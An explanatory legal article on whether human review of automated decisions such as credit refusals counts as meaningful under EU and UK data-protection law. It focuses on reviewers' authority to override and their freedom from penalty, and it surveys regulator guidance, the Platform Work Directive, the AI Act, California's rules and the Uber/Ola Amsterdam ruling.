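# Reviewer authority and freedom from penalty in human review of automated decisions

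## What makes human review of an automated decision count

In human review of an automated decision, a person checks what a computer system has concluded about an individual and can approve or change it. Banks review credit refusals this way, and employers, benefit offices, hospitals, and platforms for drivers and couriers conduct similar reviews. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the legal rules an organisation must follow depend on whether a person really took part in the decision.

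In a typical case, a loan officer opens an application that the bank's scoring system recommends refusing. The officer reads the file and thinks the recommendation is wrong, because the missed payments that lowered the score all fell during three months of illness and the applicant has since cleared them. The officer can let the refusal stand or change it to an approval. That decision depends partly on the file, but also on whether the bank's software accepts a change from someone of the officer's grade and what happened to the last colleague who made one.

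### The terms

The reviewer is the person who checks an automated decision, though some regulators use the term "assessor". A decision is solely automated if no human has meaningfully taken part in it. In its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018), the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data-protection authorities, gives the example of a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence.

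That fine involves no profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates something personal about someone, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or performance at work. If the authority tracked the driver's habits over time and set the fine accordingly, the decision would rest on a profile. A credit score is also a profile, because it predicts an applicant's behaviour from how a group of people with similar characteristics behaved.

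Decision support is the use of an automated output to inform a person's decision. The Working Party distinguished it from automated decision-making with two examples of online loans. In the first, a human decides whether to lend based on a machine-made profile. In the second, an algorithm decides, and the applicant receives the answer without any prior and meaningful human assessment. Our loan officer is supposed to be in the first situation.

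An override is a recorded decision by a reviewer that departs from the automated output. If the officer thinks the refusal is wrong but confirms it anyway, the disagreement goes unrecorded and there is no override. This differs from automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a system's output without using one's own judgement. An officer with automation bias would not have noticed the three months of illness.

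### Article 22 in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a housing benefit is a legal effect. The regulation's own example of such a decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

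Article 22 is worded as a "right", but it applies even if nobody invokes it. The Working Party read it as a general prohibition, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) later took the same view. An organisation may take a decision covered by Article 22 only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, including at least the chance to obtain human intervention, give one's side and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply to special category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin and religion.

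The Working Party wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count, oversight must come from someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision" who considers all the relevant data. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, repeats this test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* and adds that the participation must be active and not symbolic.

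A reviewer may have the authority to change a decision but not the competence to judge it. For example, a trainee whose login permits any change may be unable to tell a bad score from a good one. The opposite can also happen, as when a veteran underwriter spots an error at once but has no field in which to correct it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU extended the inquiry to an earlier stage, the score itself. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-information company. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business customers made the actual decisions.

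The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's factual finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) also highlights this dependence. The court was also worried about a gap in protection if the score were only a preparatory step, because SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation of its logic, and the bank might owe one but generally would not have the information to give it.

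The ruling makes it risky to rely on reviewers' job titles to show that a review counts, because the court looked at how lenders acted once they had the score. The court set no percentage, and its reasoning concerned an applicant, a lender and a separate scoring company. A bank that builds its own score falls outside those facts, so the Working Party's warning about fabricated human involvement is more relevant to it.

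The EU may yet amend Article 22. The European Commission proposed changes to it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop them, according to the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states announced an agreed position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations between the EU institutions come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

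### Articles 22A to 22D in the UK

On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation no longer needs a contract, a statute or explicit consent to make a solely automated decision, such as refusing someone a loan. It must still meet special conditions if the decision uses special category data, and it cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes for using personal data, for any solely automated decision.

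Article 22A also defines a solely automated decision, which the EU text does not. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says profiling is often complex, which makes its results hard for reviewers to explain or challenge. The ICO, the UK data-protection regulator, contrasts this with a manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing clocking-in data. The manager can look at the recorded times and ask whether they are right. A loan officer who sees a score of 540 and the word "refuse" has much less to question. The Act makes profiling a factor to weigh and sets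 no threshold, so heavy profiling does not by itself decide whether a review counts. But an organisation will have to show a larger contribution from its reviewer when the profile supplies more of the decision.

The draft's criteria for reviewers include the ability to influence the outcome, "discretion and authority to alter the decision", suitable training, and attention to the data behind the output. Reviewers should meet these criteria in every case, so the ICO rejects occasional spot checks, which leave the unchecked cases with no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as human involvement either, because that work ends before any particular person applies. The organisation should also record how the human took part. The draft is not final. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

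Article 22D also lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define cases as having or lacking meaningful human involvement. The government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* justify this power on the grounds that new technologies are constantly emerging.

### Before every decision, or afterwards on request

Organisations easily confuse two kinds of human involvement under these rules. A human can be involved in every case before the decision is made. If that involvement is meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated and the special rules do not apply. A human can also review a decision afterwards, when the person affected asks for it. That decision remains solely automated, and the review is one of the safeguards that make it acceptable.

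| | Review before the decision | Review on request afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a person looks at | All of them | Those in which someone asks |
| Status of the decision | Not solely automated, if the review is meaningful | Still solely automated |
| EU | Article 22 does not apply | The organisation still needs a contract, a law or explicit consent |
| UK | Articles 22B and 22C do not apply | Article 22C requires the organisation to offer it |

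The ICO's draft gives a bank's credit decisions as an example of decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The bank's system profiles customers and automatically decides whether to offer them a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. Even a careful review at that point doesn't count as meaningful involvement in the original decision, because the bank has already made it.

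Human review after an automated decision must also be meaningful. The Working Party wanted someone with "appropriate authority and capability" to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything new that the person supplies. An ICO blog post likewise treats the conditions for meaningful intervention as similar whether a human helps make the decision or reviews it afterwards, although review after a solely automated decision happens only case by case. In the UK statute, Article 22C requires "human intervention" without specifying that it must be meaningful. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, however, police and other law-enforcement bodies that withhold the usual safeguards, for instance to protect an investigation, must reconsider the decision with "meaningful human involvement".

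An organisation has much to gain by claiming that a person reviews every case. In the EU, the claim can decide whether the system is lawful. The Working Party accepted that an organisation with no contract, law or consent to rely on could still go ahead by "significantly increasing the level of human intervention". Genuine review also removes the specific duty to explain the logic of the automated decision, although the Working Party still considered an explanation good practice.

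In the UK, an organisation gains less from human involvement when it uses ordinary data, since most solely automated decisions are lawful there anyway. It still avoids Article 22C. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the article's safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. An applicant whom our loan officer refuses therefore has no right under Article 22C to receive information about the decision, make representations, have a human reconsider it, or contest it. The gain is larger with special category data. A benefits office that uses health records can avoid the restrictions in Article 22B by having an official take part in each decision.

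LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, notes that many decisions outside the special regime are still subject to review and transparency obligations under wider data-protection law or public-sector rules.

Real review costs far more than token review, in which a person signs off but has no real influence on the outcome. Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications a month and 200 applicants ask for a human to look again. At ten minutes a case, reviewing those 200 takes about 33 hours of staff time, and reviewing all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700. If staff spend only twenty seconds on each of the 10,000, the total drops to about 56 hours, and the lender can still report that a person approved every decision. These figures are invented, but the incentive to save money this way is real, and it explains why regulators look at more than whether a person signed off.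 Mistakes here can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects an €825 million fine on Uber with Article 22.

### Authority and freedom from penalty

Suppose a bank's loan officer sees the whole file before any letter goes out, has the training to read it, and concludes that the automated refusal is wrong. The refusal may still stand if the officer lacks the authority to overturn it or fears being penalized for doing so.

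The officer may lack authority, meaning the formal and practical power to change the output in the case at hand. The software may offer only an "approve" button. Or the bank's policy may let the officer change decisions but send each change to a regional manager who takes four days to answer, while the refusal letter goes out after one. The officer then has formal power to change the decision, but the applicant is refused before the change can take effect.

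A loan officer may have the authority to override an automated decision but be afraid to use it. For example, the software may let the officer change the decision without a countersignature, but the branch manager reads out each month's overrides at the team meeting, and a colleague lost a bonus when a loan granted against the score went bad. This officer lacks freedom from penalty, which is the absence of discipline, lost pay, bad appraisal or other harm for overriding in good faith. Broader software permissions would not solve this problem, just as a promise of no reprisals would not help an officer whose screen has no way to enter a change.

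The Working Party's phrase "authority and competence" covers reviewers who have no means of changing a decision, but it does not mention those who would be penalised for doing so, such as by losing a bonus. The ICO also wants reviewers to be confident that they will not be penalised for overriding a decision. That concern can arguably be read into the older European test, since the Working Party also looked for "actual influence on the result", and a reviewer who is too frightened to change anything has no such influence. An organisation could answer that influence means the power to affect the outcome, whether or not anyone uses it. The UK has chosen a test of that kind for its intelligence services. Under section 80 of the 2025 Act, their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision. For everyone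 else, Parliament's test is "meaningful human involvement", which is hard to reconcile with an opportunity that staff avoid taking because they fear a penalty.

Someone checking the bank from outside will struggle to tell these situations apart, because the output stands in each. The file contains a refusal, the officer's name and a time, and it would contain the same entries if the officer had read everything and agreed with the score, or had clicked "approve" without reading anything.

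## What data-protection regulators ask about authority and penalties

The legislation on automated decisions does not address what happens to a reviewer who overrides one. Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a decision is based solely on automated processing, and Article 22A in the UK depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved. Regulators have had to work out what those phrases mean for a loan officer who wants to change a refusal. Three regulators, the ICO, the Dutch data-protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, have written about the officer's fear of punishment.

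All three regulators did so in guidance or discussion papers. An organisation can depart from guidance and still comply with the law, so it matters how firmly each regulator put the point.

### The ICO's wording from 2019 to 2023

The ICO's version of this requirement goes back at least to April 2019, when Binns, its research fellow in AI, and Gallo, a technology policy adviser, warned in the blog post *Automated Decision Making* that organisations could make solely automated decisions by mistake. They repeated the Working Party's demand that reviewers have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, and added that complex systems bring two risks, automation bias and a lack of interpretability. Reviewers who cannot follow how a model reached its output may simply agree with it.

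Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), a legal blog's summary from the same month, covers the ICO's advice on training reviewers. Organisations should teach reviewers a healthy scepticism, give them a sense of how often the system could be wrong, and make sure they have the authority to override it and are confident that nobody will penalise them for doing so.

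The ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) uses nearly the same words. The ICO wrote that it is important for reviewers to have the authority to override the output and to feel sure that they "will not be penalised" for doing so. It added that policies and training alone cannot create that authority and confidence, and that a supportive organisational culture is also crucial.

The sentence still appears under staff training, with good reason, as a condition for the training to be effective. Suppose our loan officer spends a day learning where credit scores go wrong, then returns to a branch where the manager reads out each month's overrides. The officer will now spot more bad refusals but may still confirm them, in which case the training will mainly have increased the number of unrecorded disagreements.

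But the requirement is easy to miss because of where it appears. Earlier in the same guidance, the ICO lists the key considerations for keeping a decision out of Article 22, including active involvement, real influence and "authority and competence", but not penalties. A compliance team could reasonably pass the later sentence about penalties to whoever runs the training courses, and that person seldom controls bonuses or appraisals.

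The ICO's sentence on penalties has modest legal weight. The ICO says it generally uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, but this sentence uses neither, only "it is important that". The guidance is not a statutory code, and an organisation that ignores a good-practice recommendation faces no sanction for doing so if it complies with the law another way. The ICO is firmer about authority. When someone asks for a human to review a solely automated decision, it says the reviewer "must" have the authority and capability to change that decision.

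The ICO also calls training "pivotal" to showing that a system only supports a human decision. If fear of a penalty stops reviewers from acting on their training, the organisation loses one of the main supports for its claim that people make the decisions. This link between a lost bonus and Article 22 is indirect, and a lawyer for the bank could contest each step.

SCL's *Fully automated AI decision-making systems* reports that a second ICO blog post from 2019 asked organisations to give staff "authority, incentives and support" to override a decision when someone challenges it. The 2023 guidance repeats the phrase. The word "incentives" covers some arrangements that a ban on penalties might miss. For example, if a bank pays officers by the number of files they close, an officer who spends twenty minutes writing up an override loses money, even if the bank never disciplines anyone.

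In its 2023 text, the ICO wants reviewers to be responsible for their decision to accept or reject an output, but also free from penalty for rejecting one. The text does not explain how an employer should treat a reviewer who rejects an output carelessly.

### What the ICO's auditors look for

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its toolkit for auditing AI systems, turns these ideas into checks for auditors. Reviewers should have "appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions". The organisation should log overrides and the reasons for them, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and make sure reviewers can influence senior-level decisions. Job descriptions should reflect the reporting lines.

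The toolkit page has no item on penalties. Independence partly covers them, because an officer is hardly independent if the manager responsible for the lending target also writes the officer's appraisal. Still, an auditor could find a complete log, a sensible caseload and a well-drafted job description at a bank where everyone knows that overriding automated decisions is bad for a career. To test the 2023 sentence, the auditor would also have to ask about appraisals, bonuses and what happened after past overrides.

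The ICO also worries about the opposite failure, in which a reviewer introduces errors that the system would not have made. It wants organisations to be able to re-examine and overturn decisions in case there is "one rogue human reviewer". This is a legitimate safeguard for applicants, but it means that someone in the organisation will be checking reviewers' decisions for bad ones, and a nervous reviewer may see this as surveillance.

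### The 2026 draft and the code to come

In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO gives five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The person should:

1. assess and review the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
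5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO rules out ad hoc spot checks and asks for records. It also requires human involvement before the organisation applies the decision to anyone, while the reviewer can still change the recommendation.

These criteria include discretion and authority but not freedom from penalty. The ICO has not necessarily dropped the idea, since it describes the criteria as non-exhaustive, and Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* describes the draft as reinforcing the ICO's long-standing view of human involvement. "Discretion" may also partly cover freedom from penalty, because it means being able to choose between outcomes, and a threat to the officer's bonus narrows that choice.

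An organisation that works only from the five criteria could still meet the third with a software permission and a paragraph in a policy. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example about hiring in which a recruiter reads every candidate's score, profile and CV before deciding. A recruiter could also fit that description even if their manager punished them for departing from the ranking.

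The draft covers review after a decision separately, under "human intervention" in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*. A lender that makes solely automated decisions and reviews them on request needs that chapter as well as the five criteria.

The ICO's new guidance is still a draft, and the ICO is keeping the previous guidance available until the new version is ready, according to the draft's landing page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The larger change will come with a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare the code, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, and in June the ICO listed it among its work for 2026/27.

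Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant proceedings, and the ICO will have to do so in enforcement. The ICO has said that the draft guidance will inform the code. An applicant's lawyer would have a much stronger argument if the sentence on penalties went into the code, which a judge would have to consider, than if it stayed in the training chapter of the 2023 guidance.

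### The Dutch guidance

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), a consultation text from the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, treats penalties for reviewers as a matter of how an organisation runs its review process. It discusses them under "authority", next to sections on timing, workload and support. Organisations must check whether "assessors" may overrule the algorithm and whether they do so when necessary. In one example, a monitoring system emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system.

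Assessors may also not feel free to contradict an algorithm if their organisation is strongly hierarchical or punishes mistakes harshly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites Polish job centres, where staff who feared punishment for errors rarely went against the system. It therefore wrote that an assessor should have authority to go against the algorithm and should not "be punished for making a mistake".

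The next sentence qualifies this, since assessors may still face consequences for incorrect decisions and the organisation should be able to judge the quality of their work. The text does not define the difference between a punishment and a consequence. A workable reading is that an employer may give feedback, require more training or send a case to a second person, but should not discipline someone for an honest error. The section's accompanying questions fit this reading, because they cover what follows from quality checks and whether assessors get feedback from them.

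It does not remove the problem for the reviewer. When our loan officer decides whether to override, nobody knows yet whether the borrower will repay, so a promise that only *incorrect* overrides have consequences may sound to the officer much like a warning against overriding. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens partly acknowledges this in its consultation text, noting that holding assessors accountable for an incorrect decision may discourage them from challenging the algorithm at all.

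Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens goes further in its training section than in its section on authority. It wants assessors to be confident that they can reject an output "without facing negative consequences", and it wants trainers to cover this explicitly. It took part of its list of training topics from the ICO's 2020 draft guidance on auditing AI, which probably explains why its wording resembles the British wording. The two regulators' agreement on this point is therefore not quite independent.

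Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. It asks how long assessors usually have, how many cases they handle in a day, and whether they must reach a daily minimum. An emphasis on efficiency can leave assessors without enough time, or unwilling to take it. It also gives the example of an intermediary handling insurance claims that instructs assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Those assessors know which overrides their employer would dislike, even without a disciplinary rule.

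Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests monitoring assessors by counting how often they reject outputs and by sending them deliberately false ones to see whether they notice. But it warns that monitoring can have a "chilling effect", making assessors less inclined to question the algorithm openly. It says much depends on how the organisation conducts the monitoring and explains it to staff. Naming individuals when presenting the monthly figures is about the worst way to do it.

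Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises consultation replies from public bodies, companies, trade associations and academics. Several asked about the legal status of the document under consultation. Others feared that organisations would shift responsibility onto individual assessors for errors that stem from wider choices. They worried that the assessor's presence would lend the system legitimacy while making it harder to hold anyone to account. One suggestion was to give assessors a way to record that they disagree with the algorithm. Our loan officer would need some courage to do so at a branch that penalises overrides.

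The final version came out in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override, and monitoring that includes override rates. That summary overstates the document's force with verbs such as "requires" and "mandates". The authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), presents the document as practical help, with examples and questions for organisations designing a review, and the binding rule is still Article 22.

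Within weeks the authority applied the guidance to the Dutch tax administration. In the annexes to a letter, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the authority examined more than 100 tools that select cases such as tax returns for extra attention. The tax administration had reported human intervention for over three-quarters of these tools, and the authority told it to find out whether that intervention was meaningful.

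Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the tax administration that an employee must be able to go against the algorithm, and must do so when necessary. If, for example, time pressure or an unclear system prevents this, the decision may count as solely automated. The regulator added that the exceptions for contracts and consent do not usually apply to the tax administration, so the tool may need specific legislation if people are not meaningfully involved. It did not mention penalties, but it gave time pressure and unclear systems only as examples of obstacles.

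### The European Data Protection Supervisor's reasons

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of why reviewers' fear of consequences matters. One of the mistaken assumptions it lists about human oversight is that the people overseeing a system have the authority to decide. Operators may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. The EDPS concludes that operators can exercise real control only if they do not fear "implicit or explicit consequences" from their organisation.

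The word "implicit" makes the EDPS's phrase broader than the ICO's sentence. An employer could read the ICO's "penalised" as covering little beyond formal discipline. The EDPS's phrase also covers passing a reviewer over for promotion or quietly moving them to duller work.

The EDPS cites experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, as evidence that workplace culture affects oversight. The 1,400 participants, all professionals in hiring or lending, saw recommendations either from a system designed to reduce bias or from one without that design. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This supports the claim that employers' goals shape what reviewers do. It is weaker evidence that fear of punishment does, since people may serve their employer's interests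 out of loyalty or habit.

The EDPS's other reason is that an organisation that blames its operators may not learn from its mistakes. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame whoever was at the controls, as when investigators put an air crash down to "pilot error" and overlook poor training or a confusing cockpit. The EDPS does not want overseers of automated decisions to become "convenient scapegoats". If an operator misses a critical alert because the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle, the organisation should ask why it produced so many. A bank that disciplines an officer for a bad loan may never discover that the screen hid the applicant's other debts.

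This argument protects reviewers who approve a wrong output as well as those who override a right one. It is broader than the ICO's concern, which is with overriding, and may be more useful to an employer. An officer who expects blame for every bad result will look for the choice that is easiest to defend, which in many banks is to follow the score.

The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover culture as well as technology, including whether the organisation encourages staff to challenge outputs. Such audits would fill the gap in the ICO's toolkit. However, the EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation. A regulator or applicant can therefore use it to explain why fear undermines oversight, but cannot cite it as a rule that an employer has broken.

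### Whether a penalty alone can make a decision solely automated

No statute or regulator's text discussed here states that penalising reviewers for overrides makes an organisation's decisions solely automated. The argument has to start from the individual case, because the legal question is how each decision was made.

A bank might dock a loan officer's bonus after three overrides of its automated score. The officer reads one file carefully, agrees that the applicant cannot afford the loan, and confirms the refusal. It would be odd to call that decision solely automated, because a person assessed the data and reached a view, and the threat to the bonus did not change the result. In the next file, the officer thinks the refusal is wrong but confirms it to protect the bonus, so the score determines the outcome.

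The bank could point to the officer's unused power to change the decision. It could also reply that all employees weigh consequences, including those who work without any computer system. If pressure from an employer meant that a decision no longer involved a human, few decisions at work would count as human. This serious objection rules out treating every critical remark from a manager as a breach of Article 22.

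A reviewer's authority is weaker where any override is penalised, whatever its merits. An officer who is accountable only for careless work can still depart from the score when the file supports it, but not under a rule that costs the officer money for any departure. At the extreme, an officer who would be dismissed for any override is hard to distinguish from one with no authority at all. A regulator would have good grounds to treat decisions made under such a threat as solely automated, but would probably need more evidence if the penalty were milder.

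That evidence is likely to come from the pattern of decisions. The ICO warned in 2023 that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions "may effectively be classed as solely automated". A penalty for overriding the system makes routine agreement more likely. It also gives a regulator a reason to doubt the bank's explanation that officers agree because the score is very good. The bank would then need notes showing what officers considered in individual cases, and an officer who confirmed a refusal out of fear is unlikely to have written that down.

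If a lender's human review fails the test, the consequences differ between the EU and the UK. An EU lender needs one of Article 22's exceptions to justify the decisions it has already made. A UK lender using ordinary data may have been free to automate its decisions. But if it believed its officers were making them, it has probably been refusing applicants without telling them they could contest the result.

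## Statutes, court rulings and fines on token review

Most of what regulators have written about penalising reviewers is guidance. The EU has legislated for one industry, platform work, in which companies such as Uber and Deliveroo assign jobs to drivers and couriers through an app. The legislation forbids employers in that industry to punish the people who oversee automated decisions. The EU's AI Act and California's regulations on automated decisions address a reviewer's authority but not penalties against reviewers.

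| | Authority to override | Protection from penalty | Who enforces it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes | Data-protection authorities, courts and other national authorities | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Yes | No | National market surveillance authorities | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
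| California's regulations | Only as a condition for an exemption | No | California Privacy Protection Agency and the state attorney general | 1 January 2027 |

### The Platform Work Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its rules on those systems protect self-employed drivers as well as employees.

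Article 10(2) requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee individual automated decisions and evaluate their impact. These staff must have the "authority necessary to exercise that function, including for overriding automated decisions", and "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they do this work.

Suppose a platform's system blocks a courier for fraud because a faulty phone reported impossible journeys, and an overseer restores the account. The platform may not sack or discipline the overseer for doing so. The ban on "other adverse treatment" probably also covers a smaller bonus or a move to worse shifts.

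The protection comes with the job of oversight, whether or not a particular override is right. An overseer who restores a courier's account in good faith should therefore remain protected even if the courier turns out to have been cheating. The directive does not specify how a platform may respond to careless oversight, and national courts will probably have to settle that.

It is less clear which employees count as overseers. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. Article 11 requires platforms to give workers a contact person to discuss decisions with. The contact person must have competence, training and authority, but Article 11 does not mention protection from dismissal, as Article 10(2) does. A platform could argue that an employee who signs suspensions or answers drivers' questions does not oversee the system and so has no special protection.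 Article 10(2) weakens that argument because it refers to overriding decisions, which people do in individual cases.

An overseer may also find retaliation hard to prove. If a platform dismisses a driver and the facts suggest it did so because the driver used rights under the directive, Article 23 generally makes the platform prove that it had another reason. The directive gives this protection to people who do platform work but has no equivalent for overseers. An overseer dismissed a month after repeatedly overriding automated decisions would have to rely on ordinary national rules of evidence.

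The directive removes one reason for token review. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, its Article 11 applies to any decision that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform cannot avoid it by having a person sign off on the decision. A driver can still request a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks.

Data-protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 of the directive "as far as data-protection matters are concerned". They can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher ceiling of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. It is debatable whether sacking an overseer is a data-protection matter, and such a claim may fit more naturally in an employment court. In proceedings under the directive, courts can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material.

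Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Haász also reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of it. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) also counts four. A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only three, leaving out Lithuania, and reported that about half of the other states were debating legislation. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

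The delay matters because a directive binds member states, and individuals cannot normally enforce it directly against a private company. In France, where the government is still drafting its implementing law, an overseer at a delivery platform cannot yet sue the employer under Article 10(2). French courts must nevertheless interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Even full transposition would not help our loan officer, because a bank is not a labour platform.

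### The EU AI Act

The AI Act will cover the loan officer because it treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many systems used in hiring, managing workers and deciding on public benefits.

Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and decide in any particular situation to "disregard, override or reverse" the output. A credit system with only an "approve" button would fail this requirement.

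Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer and which in our example is the bank. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The article does not mention dismissal, discipline or pay. A lawyer for the loan officer could argue that support includes backing from managers when an override proves unpopular. The bank could answer that a manual and a help desk are sufficient support, and the wording permits that reading.

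The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. These protections may cover a loan officer who tells a regulator that the bank punishes staff for overriding automated decisions. They do not cover the override itself, because changing a refusal to an approval is not a report of a breach.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, including those for credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. National market surveillance authorities will enforce the duties against most deployers. For a bank's credit system, that authority will usually be the financial supervisor.

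Until then, an EU bank's reviewers depend on Article 22 of the GDPR and the consumer credit rules.

### California's exemption for human involvement

California's regulations address reviewer authority through an exemption. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people have duties under the regulations, including giving those people notice. The regulations define this technology as replacing or substantially replacing human decision-making. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes a "carveout" for decisions with human involvement, which exempts businesses that qualify from these duties.

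The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three conditions. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the regulations, simplified and narrowed the definition of automated technology in May 2025 after broad criticism.

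This gives reviewers no rights. A business may deny its staff any power to change decisions, as long as it then complies with the duties for automated technology. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to Sourcepoint, a company that sells privacy software. The agency and the state attorney general can enforce the rules, but consumers generally cannot sue over them.

The conditions do not mention penalties either. A lender could claim the exemption by pointing to a loan officer's software permissions, even if its managers cut the bonus of anyone who used them. The agency's best reply would rely on the words "based on" in the third condition. If an officer loses money for any override, whatever the file contains, the officer's analysis no longer decides the case. The agency would need evidence from inside the lender to make that argument, because the permissions alone would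 look adequate.

### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal

So far, European courts have judged human review under Article 22 of the GDPR. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software flagged suspicious activity, but that a specialist team in Kraków investigated and two employees had to agree before an account was closed. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it, finding that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not adequately explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge. In the Ola case, the court also treated some decisions, including deductions from drivers' pay, as solely automated.

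A second signature adds little if neither person can judge the evidence or overrule the software, even though it makes Uber's procedure sound stricter than the many bank credit reviews that one officer signs. The ruling shows that a company can lose without anyone proving that its reviewers were careless. The drivers had no way of knowing what happened in Kraków, and Uber, which did know, lost on this point because it had not given the court enough detail.

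The court decided the case by asking whether the reviewers had any real part in the decision. It did not rule on whether they were afraid to disagree with the software.

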